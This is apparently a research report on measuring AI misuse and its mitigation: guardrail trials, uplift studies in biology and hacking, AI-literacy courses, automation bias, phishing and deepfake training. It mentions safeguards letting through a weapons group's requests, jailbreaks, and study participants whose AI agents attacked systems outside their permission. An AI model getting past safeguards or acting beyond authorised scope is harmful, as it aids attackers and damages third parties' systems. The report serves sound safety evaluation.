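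Detected cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity. Such a study can show which techniques these attackers used, but may miss the most skilled attackers.

A ban can also come too late to prevent much harm. Anthropic's safeguards let through some requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets. By the time Anthropic banned the group, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude. The group's one known test launch appears to have failed.

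An absence of cases is hard to interpret too. In a report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The models' guardrails may have deterred people, but Fable 5 came out only in June, and attackers could still use Opus models with weaker protection.

Even if every successful attack were recorded, one year of data would be weak evidence of the guardrail's effect. In the hypothetical with 100 attempts and no switching to other models, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 24% with the guardrail and 5% without it.

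A systematic search is better than a collection of striking cases. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives a sense of what share of the efforts were worrying, but only among users whom Anthropic could link to those institutions. Reviewing a random sample of all conversations would give a broader estimate, but if 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to check a million to find about ten.

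### Staggered roll-outs

A company could learn more from a staged release, especially if it randomly assigned accounts to receive the new guardrail in, say, the first, fifth or ninth week. A newly popular jailbreak or a surge in fraud should affect accounts with the guardrail and accounts still waiting for it equally, because both groups are using the model in the same weeks. In a simple comparison before and after a release, such events could affect one period more than the other.

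*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that companies already offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. Comparing customers across these would be misleading because they choose their platform. Random timing avoids this problem.

The company would have to measure misuse in the same way in both groups. A new classifier detects cases that the old one missed, so accounts with the new classifier could appear to contain more misuse. To prevent this, the company could also run the new classifier on the waiting accounts, recording flags without blocking anything. Reviewers who don't know which group an account belongs to could then count the users who obtained substantial harmful help. They should also check some conversations that the classifier didn't flag, since it will miss some misuse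 in both groups.

Harmful cases are rare, so the groups being compared have to be very large. If 1 account in 10,000 obtained harmful help and the guardrail halved that rate, the company would need about 470,000 accounts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No laboratory trial could recruit that many people, but a company that bans millions of accounts in six months could plausibly run a trial that large.

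The company could also use the logs to measure how long blocked users keep trying. Some evidence on persistence would then replace the guess in Clymer and colleagues' model. The company could count false positives at the same time.

Displacement would remain a problem, because a user who leaves for another model looks like a success in the company's data. Someone with several accounts might also move a request from a guarded account to one that doesn't have the guardrail yet, which would exaggerate the guardrail's effect. Assigning all accounts that share an organisation or payment details to the same group would reduce such switching, though not among people with false identities. If the company staggered the roll-out by region, competitors could check whether similar requests to their own models rose in each region as the guardrail arrived, but nobody would see requests to an open-weight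 model on a private computer.

Delaying a new guardrail for some users is reasonable when the company doesn't yet know whether it works better than the existing one. If a jailbreak gives users serious help with weapons, the company should release the fix to everyone at once, even though it would have no comparison group.

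## Does teaching people to use AI increase the harm they could do?

A course in using AI could make a would-be attacker more capable, but no published trial appears to have tested this directly. Such a trial would randomly assign some people to the course, then measure everyone's performance on a misuse task or a proxy for one. The available evidence comes from comparisons of skilled and unskilled users and from randomised studies of harmless work.

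### What novices leave unused

The Scale AI and SecureBio study of biology novices shows that the elicitation gap can be large. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone did much better than novices using models on two of the study's tests, though the novices did as well or better on two others.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.239 |
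| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.183 |
| Human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | about zero |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | −0.067 |

Some of the gap on the first two tests would probably take very little teaching to close. Participants may have chosen a weaker model, left out part of the question or overruled a correct answer. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In molecular biology, a novice who gave the whole question to a strong model and kept its answer might have scored nearly twice as high as the average novice.

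The same habit would backfire in a laboratory, where Active Site's novices often got wrong DNA sequences from their models. A useful course would therefore have to teach people when to trust a model. Users' own impressions may be a poor guide to what the course should cover. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, compared with 35% for explanations of concepts. Yet the researchers think correcting major errors may account for more of the improvement than explaining concepts does.

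People sometimes do better with a model than the model does alone, so a model's own score is not a strict upper limit on what training could achieve. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is an example, but it is weak evidence because a few participants found questions from that test online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to hack a practice network for eight hours. They paired participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair the programming agent Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People with the agent scored an average of 66 points for the weaknesses they found, and people without it averaged 27. The agent working alone scored 76, so the people using it did not seem to improve its score.

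But 13 of the 20 people with AI broke into the internal part of the network, which the agent alone did not reach, compared with 3 of the 20 people without AI. Yu and colleagues ran the agent by itself only once, so its failure may have been bad luck. Even if it had the same 65% chance of getting in as the people using it, a single run would fail about a third of the time. Still, the result suggests that a skilled person can sometimes get further with a model than the model would alone. If so, training could do more than close the elicitation gap.

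### Does skill with AI predict success?

Researchers who run uplift studies expect skill to matter, though the measurements are less clear. Experts interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considered differences in AI skill especially important, because results depend on how people write prompts, interpret answers and combine tools. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to deliberately vary training where they can, along with other factors likely to amplify harm.

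The evidence that most supports the idea that AI training increases potential harm comes from a 24-hour university hacking competition, where teams solved security puzzles on practice systems. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 competitors and analysed their conversations with an AI assistant. Competitors with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The experienced group also used recognised prompting techniques far more often.

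However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, so people with high scores had also practised solving security challenges. The gap between 62% and 27% therefore reflects their skill with AI, their skill at hacking and their motivation to practise. A course in prompting might produce only a small part of the gap.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that AI skill can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. They report that 64% of competitors with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience reached intermediate or high scores. That percentage is hard to reconcile with their participant counts, which imply that this group had at most three people. The conclusion may be right, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

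People with little AI experience were about half of the participants, but their conversations contained 91% of the guardrail errors. The puzzles were legitimate, so many of these refusals were probably false positives that a clearer request would have avoided. Would-be attackers may also meet fewer refusals as they gain experience.

By contrast, in the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI was more helpful for growing cells to people with more previous AI experience (P = 0.12). Among participants with access to AI, heavier use was associated with somewhat better odds of success (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The data are consistent with heavier use reducing the odds of success, having no effect or increasing them substantially.

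This is weak evidence against training. How much someone uses a model is a poor measure of skill, since a person who is stuck may ask far more questions than one who is doing well. Everyone in the trial had also taken the same four-hour course, which could have reduced the differences between experienced and inexperienced users. A trial with 153 people also has little statistical power to show that AI helps one kind of person more than another.

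The course may not have changed people's habits much. It included exercises on showing images to a model, which seems useful for judging whether cells look healthy, but 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image during the eight weeks. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed.

In Yu and colleagues' hacking study, people who used the model more tended to score higher, but some people with similar amounts of use got very different results. The findings may differ from Active Site's because an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack once someone has given it a sensible direction, while a person growing cells still has to do everything by hand.

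### Randomised studies of ordinary work

Randomised studies of AI skills are easier to run on harmless work. Two recent ones, of ordinary employees and students, give some idea of what teaching can and can't do.

Microsoft researchers ran the larger study at Gap Inc., an American clothing retailer. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 388 employees, working in 194 pairs, to one of two versions of an AI training day. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

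Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked, while the other half followed a structured protocol in which they met by video, talked the plan through and asked Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Pairs using the protocol scored 10.68 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.63 for the others. Only 71 of the 97 pairs using the protocol produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 others.

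The researchers held all the unstructured sessions in the morning and all the structured ones in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. The language model that graded the documents also gave longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length reduced the gap from about 5 points to 3.3. At least 23 pairs never managed to meet by video. This protocol clearly did not help, but the results are not enough to conclude that structure makes people worse at using AI.

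The employees then worked alone on a second task. The afternoon group had a lesson on treating AI as a "thought partner", with practice in refining its answers through conversation, while the morning group had a standard lesson on Copilot's features. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, which was not a significant difference. Because most documents got full marks, Farach and colleagues decided after seeing the results to compare the share with a perfect score as well. It was 77% after the partnership lesson and 62% after the standard one.

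More than half the afternoon group and over a third of the morning group never submitted a document for the second task. The apparent benefit of the partnership lesson disappears when everyone assigned to each group is counted, with 67 of 194 people (35%) producing a perfect document after that lesson and 76 of 194 (39%) after the standard one. Some of the people who didn't submit probably left because it was the end of a long day, so this doesn't show that the lesson was harmful, but it makes the 77% figure poor evidence that the lesson worked.

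In the other study, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. The researchers treated the students as stand-ins for early-career knowledge workers. They randomly assigned some to use only the free version of ChatGPT and others to use textbooks, videos and other traditional resources. The ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 on the final exam, and the other group averaged 0.48. The analysis excluded students who dropped out, 20 from the group without AI and 9 from the ChatGPT group.

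Students who were better at questioning a model and checking its answers gained more from ChatGPT, while those with better grades did not. Anand and Idan conclude that firms should provide short courses in these skills. But they didn't assign anyone to such a course, so the study can't show that teaching the skills would produce the same gains. They also describe the measure of skill inconsistently, first as the students' own assessment and later as inferred from the students' behaviour.

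Anand and Idan did test other kinds of help on students who knew little about the subject and were using ChatGPT.

| Help given to novices using ChatGPT | Average exam score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38 |
| A fourth hour of study each day | 0.37 |
| A roadmap of the topics to learn, in order | 0.45 |

The roadmap's benefit narrowly missed statistical significance. It seemed to help most with students less skilled with AI, who may not have known what to ask. Because the roadmap teaches some of the subject, this suggests that a little subject knowledge can partly replace skill with AI. Extra time alone made no difference.

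### From office work to misuse

These studies give good reason to doubt that every AI course makes people more capable. Gap's employees produced worse documents after being taught a method that sounded sensible, and an extra hour a day did not help the students. Would-be attackers who took a short general course might gain just as little.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that studies of helpful work usually have clear standards for success and measure the average user, whereas safety researchers worry about a determined person working towards a hidden goal. An employee's mediocre plan can still be useful, but a difficult attack may need every step to work. Learning to catch one more mistake could therefore help an attacker a great deal, or not at all if another step still fails.

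Averages can also hide gains among the people who matter most. Suppose 5 out of 100 students could already finish a task, and a course enables 5 more to finish it but helps no one else. The course has doubled the number of successes, although the typical student learned nothing useful.

Office workers using Copilot to write a plan rarely face refusals, but people trying to misuse a model do. Training could therefore affect misuse more than office work if it helps people keep going after a refusal. The competition results are consistent with this, though a refusal to help with a legitimate puzzle may be much easier to get past than a refusal to help with a real attack.

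Motivation also differs. Many of Gap's employees left before finishing the last exercise of the day, while an attacker may choose to practise for months. One competitor in Tang and colleagues' study started with no security knowledge, but kept asking the assistant for explanations and used what they learned on the next puzzle. They finished with the second-highest score among people with no experience, and later said they could not have solved several of the puzzles without the assistant.

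So a person can learn to use a model by using it. Public AI courses are therefore less worrying than one might conclude from the argument that training amplifies potential harm, because a motivated attacker turned away from a course could get much of the same practice alone. Closing the courses would probably do little to stop attackers and would deprive everyone else of the training.

### Testing people who know how to use AI

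The possibility that users will improve is a bigger problem for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they would perform if a developer released the model and people became much better at using AI over the next few years.

A trial of untrained volunteers addresses only the first question. Its results may be a reasonable guide for a company that can tighten its guardrails later, but a poor one to the long-term risk of an open-weight model, because developers can't withdraw the model once users have learned to get more from it. Before releasing such a model, a developer should want to know what a practised user could do with it.

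Developers can get closer to this by recruiting people who already use AI well. Anthropic did so in a 2026 planning trial, but every team included an experienced AI user, so the trial could not measure how much that experience helped.

A randomised trial of training could use security puzzles like those in Tang and colleagues' competition, which are legal and safe to publish. Suppose a course raised success on one puzzle from 27% to 62%, which is the full gap between inexperienced and experienced users. Researchers would then need about 28 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the course closed a third of that gap, they would need about 240 per group. That is more than most uplift studies recruit, but the trial would not require giving anyone a dangerous model.

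These results might soon be out of date, because newer AI agents need less skilful prompting. Tang and colleagues gave the competition's puzzles to several autonomous agents. The best one earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours and for less than $100. It wrote its own prompts and chose its own tools, so the user's prompting skill no longer mattered. The choice of model still mattered, since the same agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest of the three models tested.

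If training matters less because untrained people can now do as well as trained ones, the risk has gone up. Suppose that 10% of untrained people and 25% of trained people can complete an attack with today's model, and that 25% of both groups can with next year's agent. A trial of the training would find an effect of 15 percentage points this year and none next year, even though untrained people, who greatly outnumber trained ones, would have become two and a half times as likely to succeed. Evaluators therefore need to report the success rate of each group as well as the difference between them.

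User skill still matters for now. In Yu and colleagues' November 2026 study, all 20 people with AI began by handing the whole job to the agent, but they later intervened a total of 1,131 times. In almost half of those interventions, they told the agent what to do next. The largest share of interventions came after the agent had gained some access and was trying to get further. A course on using today's agents might spend less time on the wording of prompts and more on choosing a direction and noticing when the agent is stuck.

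Directing an agent also means keeping it within limits, which matters for people who intend no harm. Of the 20 people with AI, 15 tested systems they did not have permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. On a real network, a well-meaning security tester could damage someone else's system this way. A course that taught people to give agents more freedom, but not how to enforce limits, could make such accidents more common.

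## Does training protect ordinary users and the people AI is used against?

Some courses teach ordinary users to catch an AI model's mistakes, or teach people to recognise deception, in order to prevent harm. Trials of these courses measure harm that people suffer or cause by mistake, and do not show any reduction in an attacker's uplift.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations,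 while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

Doctors who were offered the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. ChatGPT can't have misled the rest, so the drop was probably even larger among doctors who consulted it.

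Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from bad advice. But both groups had taken the course, and without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether it helped. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points instead of 14, the course prevented 11 points of loss, or 44% of the harm, but if they would also have lost 14, it prevented none.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study, followed 185 medical students who had a lecture on AI's limits and then worked on cases with AI. It also had no comparison group without the lecture. The students' accuracy rose overall, with 65 improving and 26 getting worse. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction said AI had influenced them more than the others did. So the students seem to have noticed when AI changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

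### Why a trial needs both right and wrong answers

If the AI in a trial is always right, over-reliance can't show up in the results, because someone who copies every answer gets a perfect score. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how much over-reliance such a trial can miss. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

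| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a difference of less than 3 points when the suggestion was right and almost 26 points when it was wrong. If the researchers had tested only correct suggestions, they would have concluded that experience hardly mattered. A course that taught beginners to check suggestions as carefully as experts do would look nearly useless in such a trial.

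Whether training helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a course lowers the share of wrong AI answers that people accept from 80% to 50%, but raises the share of right answers they reject from 5% to 15%. For simplicity, assume that anyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and anyone who rejects a right answer makes a mistake.

| | Mistakes per 100 cases before the course | Mistakes per 100 cases after the course |
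|---|---|---|
| Trial, where the AI is wrong half the time | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Ordinary work, where the AI is wrong 10% of the time | 12.5 | 18.5 |

The trial would find that the course prevents ten mistakes per 100 cases, but in ordinary work the course would cause six extra mistakes per 100. Researchers often have to plant more errors than a real model would make, because otherwise they would need far more cases. To avoid being misled, they can report results separately for the model's right and wrong answers, so that readers can recalculate the total for a realistic error rate.

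### A technical fix on top of training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a technical measure against over-reliance. Seventy-two doctors, all of whom had received AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic-light colour. Each rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families.

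Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is good evidence that a technical measure can add to training. But because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether the cues would work just as well without training. If they would, a hospital could install them and skip the 20 hours of training.

The cues may work less well in a real clinic. Half the cases in the trial contained errors, which is an unusually high share. Researchers also planted those errors in the recommendations, and three other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they all tend to make. A rating for each case does show a doctor where to look, though, so it is less likely than a general warning to make doctors distrust good advice.

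### Phishing training at a health system

The largest randomised trial in this area tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed simulated phishing emails sent once a month to each of 19,789 employees for eight months in 2023. Employees in the four training groups who clicked the link saw a lesson about phishing, while those in the control group saw an error page. The lessons were either static pages or interactive exercises, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just clicked on.

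Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The table shows results for four of the ten emails, averaged across the four training groups.

| Simulated email | No training | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% clicked | 1.1% clicked |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
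| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. An attacker also usually needs only one person to click. If ten employees received an average email and decided independently, the chance of at least one click would be 77% without training and 72% with it.

The effect was small partly because few people got much training. Only employees who clicked saw a lesson, so about 9,000 of the roughly 15,800 people in the training groups saw one over eight months. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers spent several minutes on the material, found much larger benefits.

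Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues warn that people who finish a lesson may already be more cautious. They also point out that finishing a static lesson brought no such benefit, which suggests that the interactive content helped. But employees could finish a static lesson by pressing a button, whereas they had to answer every question to finish an interactive one, so finishing the interactive lesson may have been a better sign that an employee was conscientious.

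The medical centre also requires a longer security course every year. If the course helped but its effect wore off, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who took it ten months earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between clicking and time since the course. That result could also mean the benefit never fades, but earlier research makes this unlikely. In studies they cite, scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

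Some researchers suspect that showing people a lesson after they click on a simulated phishing email can backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 of these emails between 2016 and 2020. After clicking and receiving the lesson, an employee was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next email, depending on how the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between people. The effect was stronger when the two emails used similar tricks. It largely disappeared when the lesson page appealed to emotion or encouraged people to report suspicious emails.

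However, everyone who clicked in that study saw a lesson, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who clicked and saw nothing. The click itself may have caused the increase. Ho and colleagues had that comparison group and found a small benefit, so their result is the better guide to whether lessons help or harm on average.

### What changes when AI writes the email

Neither study shows how well training works against AI-written phishing. Ho and colleagues used templates from a commercial training library, and Hydari and colleagues' data end in February 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

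The usual advice may have become less useful since then. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes a short course that taught volunteers nine signs of phishing before they sorted realistic synthetic emails. One sign was bad grammar, although few of the emails contained obvious errors. Two others were generic greetings and a lack of personal detail. A fraudster can easily avoid all three by using a chatbot.

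Most of the remaining signs concern the link, the sender, the attachment or what the email asks for. Better writing doesn't hide a mismatched address or a request for a bank account number. A course could therefore focus on these signs, though researchers would still have to test it on AI-written emails.

### Better detection or more suspicion

A person who becomes suspicious of everything will avoid more scams but also ignore more genuine messages. To tell suspicion from skill at spotting fakes, researchers need to count both the fakes that people correctly flag (hits) and the genuine items they wrongly flag (false alarms).

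In the following invented example, people receive 1,000 messages, 50 of which are scams.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 30 of 50 (60%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 1.5 |
| After a course that increases suspicion | 40 of 50 (80%) | 228 of 950 (24%) | 1.5 |
| After a course that improves detection | 40 of 50 (80%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 2.1 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell fakes from genuine items, however cautious they are:

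d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of zero means guessing. On a test containing only scams, people who took either course would score 80%. But people who took the suspicion course flag 133 more genuine messages to catch ten more scams.

That trade can still be worthwhile. A pensioner who phones the bank before sending money loses a few minutes each time and might protect her savings. But a nurse who ignores a genuine message about a patient could harm the patient.

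Ho and colleagues counted only clicks on simulated phishing, so the 1.7-point improvement could come from skill, suspicion or both. They also describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees did no better than employees who got only emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. This suggests much of the benefit of phishing lessons comes from reminding people to be careful.

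A trial of media literacy tips separates the two effects more clearly. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, randomly assigned 1,012 Americans to read about 200 words of general tips, about 200 words of specific tips, or none. The general tips advised people to be sceptical, notice their emotions and check whether images are authentic. The specific tips described signs of AI-made images, such as extra fingers, garbled text and blurry backgrounds. Everyone then rated 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

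| Tips | Average belief in false headlines | Average belief in real headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.55 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.58 |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

General tips lowered belief in real and false headlines by almost the same amount, so they mostly made people more suspicious. Measuring only belief in false headlines would have made these tips look successful. Specific tips slightly improved people's ability to tell real headlines from false ones, but they lowered belief in real headlines just as much as the general tips did. Participants rated the headlines right after reading the tips, so the trial can't show how long the improvement lasts.

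### Spotting AI-made faces and text

After training, people can catch many more fakes and still be guessing. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training, with examples of typical flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and ten practice faces with feedback. They tested people with ordinary ability and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The false-alarm rates in the table are approximate, calculated from each group's average sensitivity and bias.

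| Group | AI faces flagged as fake | Real faces flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | about 46% |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | about 51% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | about 37% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | about 36% |

Untrained people found the AI faces more convincing than real ones. Training removed this bias, but ordinary people then flagged about half of the fakes and about half of the real faces, which is no better than chance. The trained super-recognisers caught many more fakes without flagging more real faces, so they were better at telling the two apart. An organisation that checks identities might benefit more from training a few such people than from training its whole staff.

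Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. They didn't retest anyone, but they cite another study in which the effect of training lasted at least 20 days. They expect training effects to shrink as image generators leave fewer visible flaws.

Another way to rule out mere suspicion is to have people choose between a real item and a fake shown together. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) did this with 254 native Czech speakers. Each person saw 17 scored pairs of short texts, one by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. The researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback either after every pair or only at the end. People with immediate feedback were right 65.1%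 of the time on average, compared with 55.4% for the others. The immediate-feedback group's accuracy rose during the session, so its average probably understates how accurate the group was by the end.

Even with feedback, people were wrong about a third of the time. But feedback also taught them when to trust their own judgment, which may be the more valuable result. Without it, people made the most errors when they felt most certain, a problem that feedback largely removed. The trial took place in a single session, so it can't show whether the skill lasted. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) found no benefit from feedback when people rated online profiles one at a time. Judging a single text is harder than choosing between two, and closer to what people do when they open an email.

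Recognising AI-written text would protect people from little fraud anyway, because a real bank may use a chatbot to write its letters and a fraudster can still write his own. The useful skill is recognising a fraudulent request, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### When a technical fix may protect more people

Ho and colleagues suspect that technical measures would protect organisations more than phishing training does. They suggest password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, and hardware security keys, which prevent a thief from logging in with a stolen password alone. Both can protect employees who believe a phishing email, but the trial didn't test either measure. They also wouldn't stop an employee from transferring money to a fraudster.

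People sometimes detect fakes better than software does. *Is this real?* compared the two on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or videos. People beat the software on videos but struggled with images, while the software was more accurate on images than on videos. Nobody in the study received training, so it can't show whether a short course would help more than the software. The best choice may differ between a faked profile photo and a faked video of a politician.

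A company whose programmers use AI faces a similar choice between security training and an automated scanner that searches code for flaws. The trials above don't involve code, and office workers' success at spotting phishing is weak evidence that programmers will notice security flaws. A suitable trial would randomly assign programmers to a security course, give them all an AI assistant that sometimes suggests unsafe code, and count the security flaws in what they submit. It should also count working features, because a programmer who rejects every suggestion may submit safe code but complete few features.

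Researchers would learn more by testing the course and the scanner together than by testing them separately. Suppose programmers who take the course catch 50% of the flaws and the scanner catches 70%. If the scanner finds everything the programmers find, the two together catch 70%, and the course adds nothing. If they miss different flaws, together they could catch all of them. Separate trials would give the same two figures in both cases.

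### The EU's AI-literacy duty

The European Union requires many organisations to provide some form of AI training. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally obliged them to ensure adequate AI competence among staff and others involved in using AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this duty, but lawmakers kept a weaker version in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation was due to enter into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

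Companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of competence. So an employer could apparently meet the duty without showing that training changed anyone's behaviour.

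The change is understandable because no employer can guarantee what every employee will learn, but an organisation can comply fully with a training rule and gain little from it. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 84% of employees were up to date with the compulsory security course, and those who had taken it recently were no less likely to be fooled.

Article 4 is also aimed at people who work with AI systems, so it does not directly protect a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter or a voter who sees a faked video.

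Employers could find out cheaply whether their courses work. A company that plans to train 2,000 people anyway could randomly choose 1,000 to go first. Before the others start, it could give everyone the same task with an AI assistant whose answers include a few planted errors, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right ones it rejects. If the company could delay the second group's training for six months, repeating the task then with new errors would show whether the first group had kept what it learned.

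## What can mislead these studies, and how long do their results last?

A trial with the right groups and enough people can still mislead, for example if the model changes halfway through or people in the group without AI use it anyway. Paskov and colleagues discussed such problems with researchers in July and August 2025. Of the 53 people they approached, 16 agreed to an interview. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so we learn little from the interviews about trials inside these companies.

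The same kind of mistake can make a guardrail look stronger or weaker, depending on which group the mistake affects. The table uses the invented guardrail trial from earlier.

| What goes wrong | No AI | Guarded | Unguarded | Effect of the guardrail | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | 17% | 7 points | 58% |
| The company adds refusals to the "unguarded" model | 5% | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 44% |
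| Some people in the no-AI group secretly use AI | 7% | 10% | 17% | 7 points | 70% |
| Some people in the guarded group secretly use another model | 5% | 12% | 17% | 5 points | 42% |

### Models that change during a trial

Companies can update a model or its filters during a study without telling the researchers. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study had started to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems and consider only this one specific to language models.

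The guardrail looks weaker than it is if the new refusals reach the group that should have an unguarded model, and stronger than the one the researchers set out to test if they reach the guarded group. Researchers can also mistake the effect of a model upgrade for the effect of a training course. Suppose half the volunteers take a two-week course before starting the task, and the company upgrades the model during those two weeks. The trained group then does all its work with the better model, while the untrained group did much of its work with the old one.

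An update that reaches every AI group at the same time does less damage, because the comparison between those groups stays fair, but the result then describes a changing product instead of one model. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, the second only four days before the trial ended. Their result therefore applies to the leading models of that summer, and mostly to the older ones.

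The best remedy is for the developer to agree to keep one version available, with the same filters, until the trial ends. Researchers should also test all the groups in the same weeks. If the developer won't agree to a fixed version, researchers can send the model the same questions every day and record the refusals, which would at least show when something changed.

### Secret use of AI

One interviewee expected cheating to be a bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials, because anyone with a phone can get a chatbot, while people in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug.

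In the table, if one in six people in the group without AI secretly uses an unguarded model and does as well as the people assigned to it, that group's success rate rises from 5% to 7%. The measured uplift falls, but the share of uplift removed rises from 58% to 70%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. Cheating in this group makes the model look safer and the guardrail look more effective than they are.

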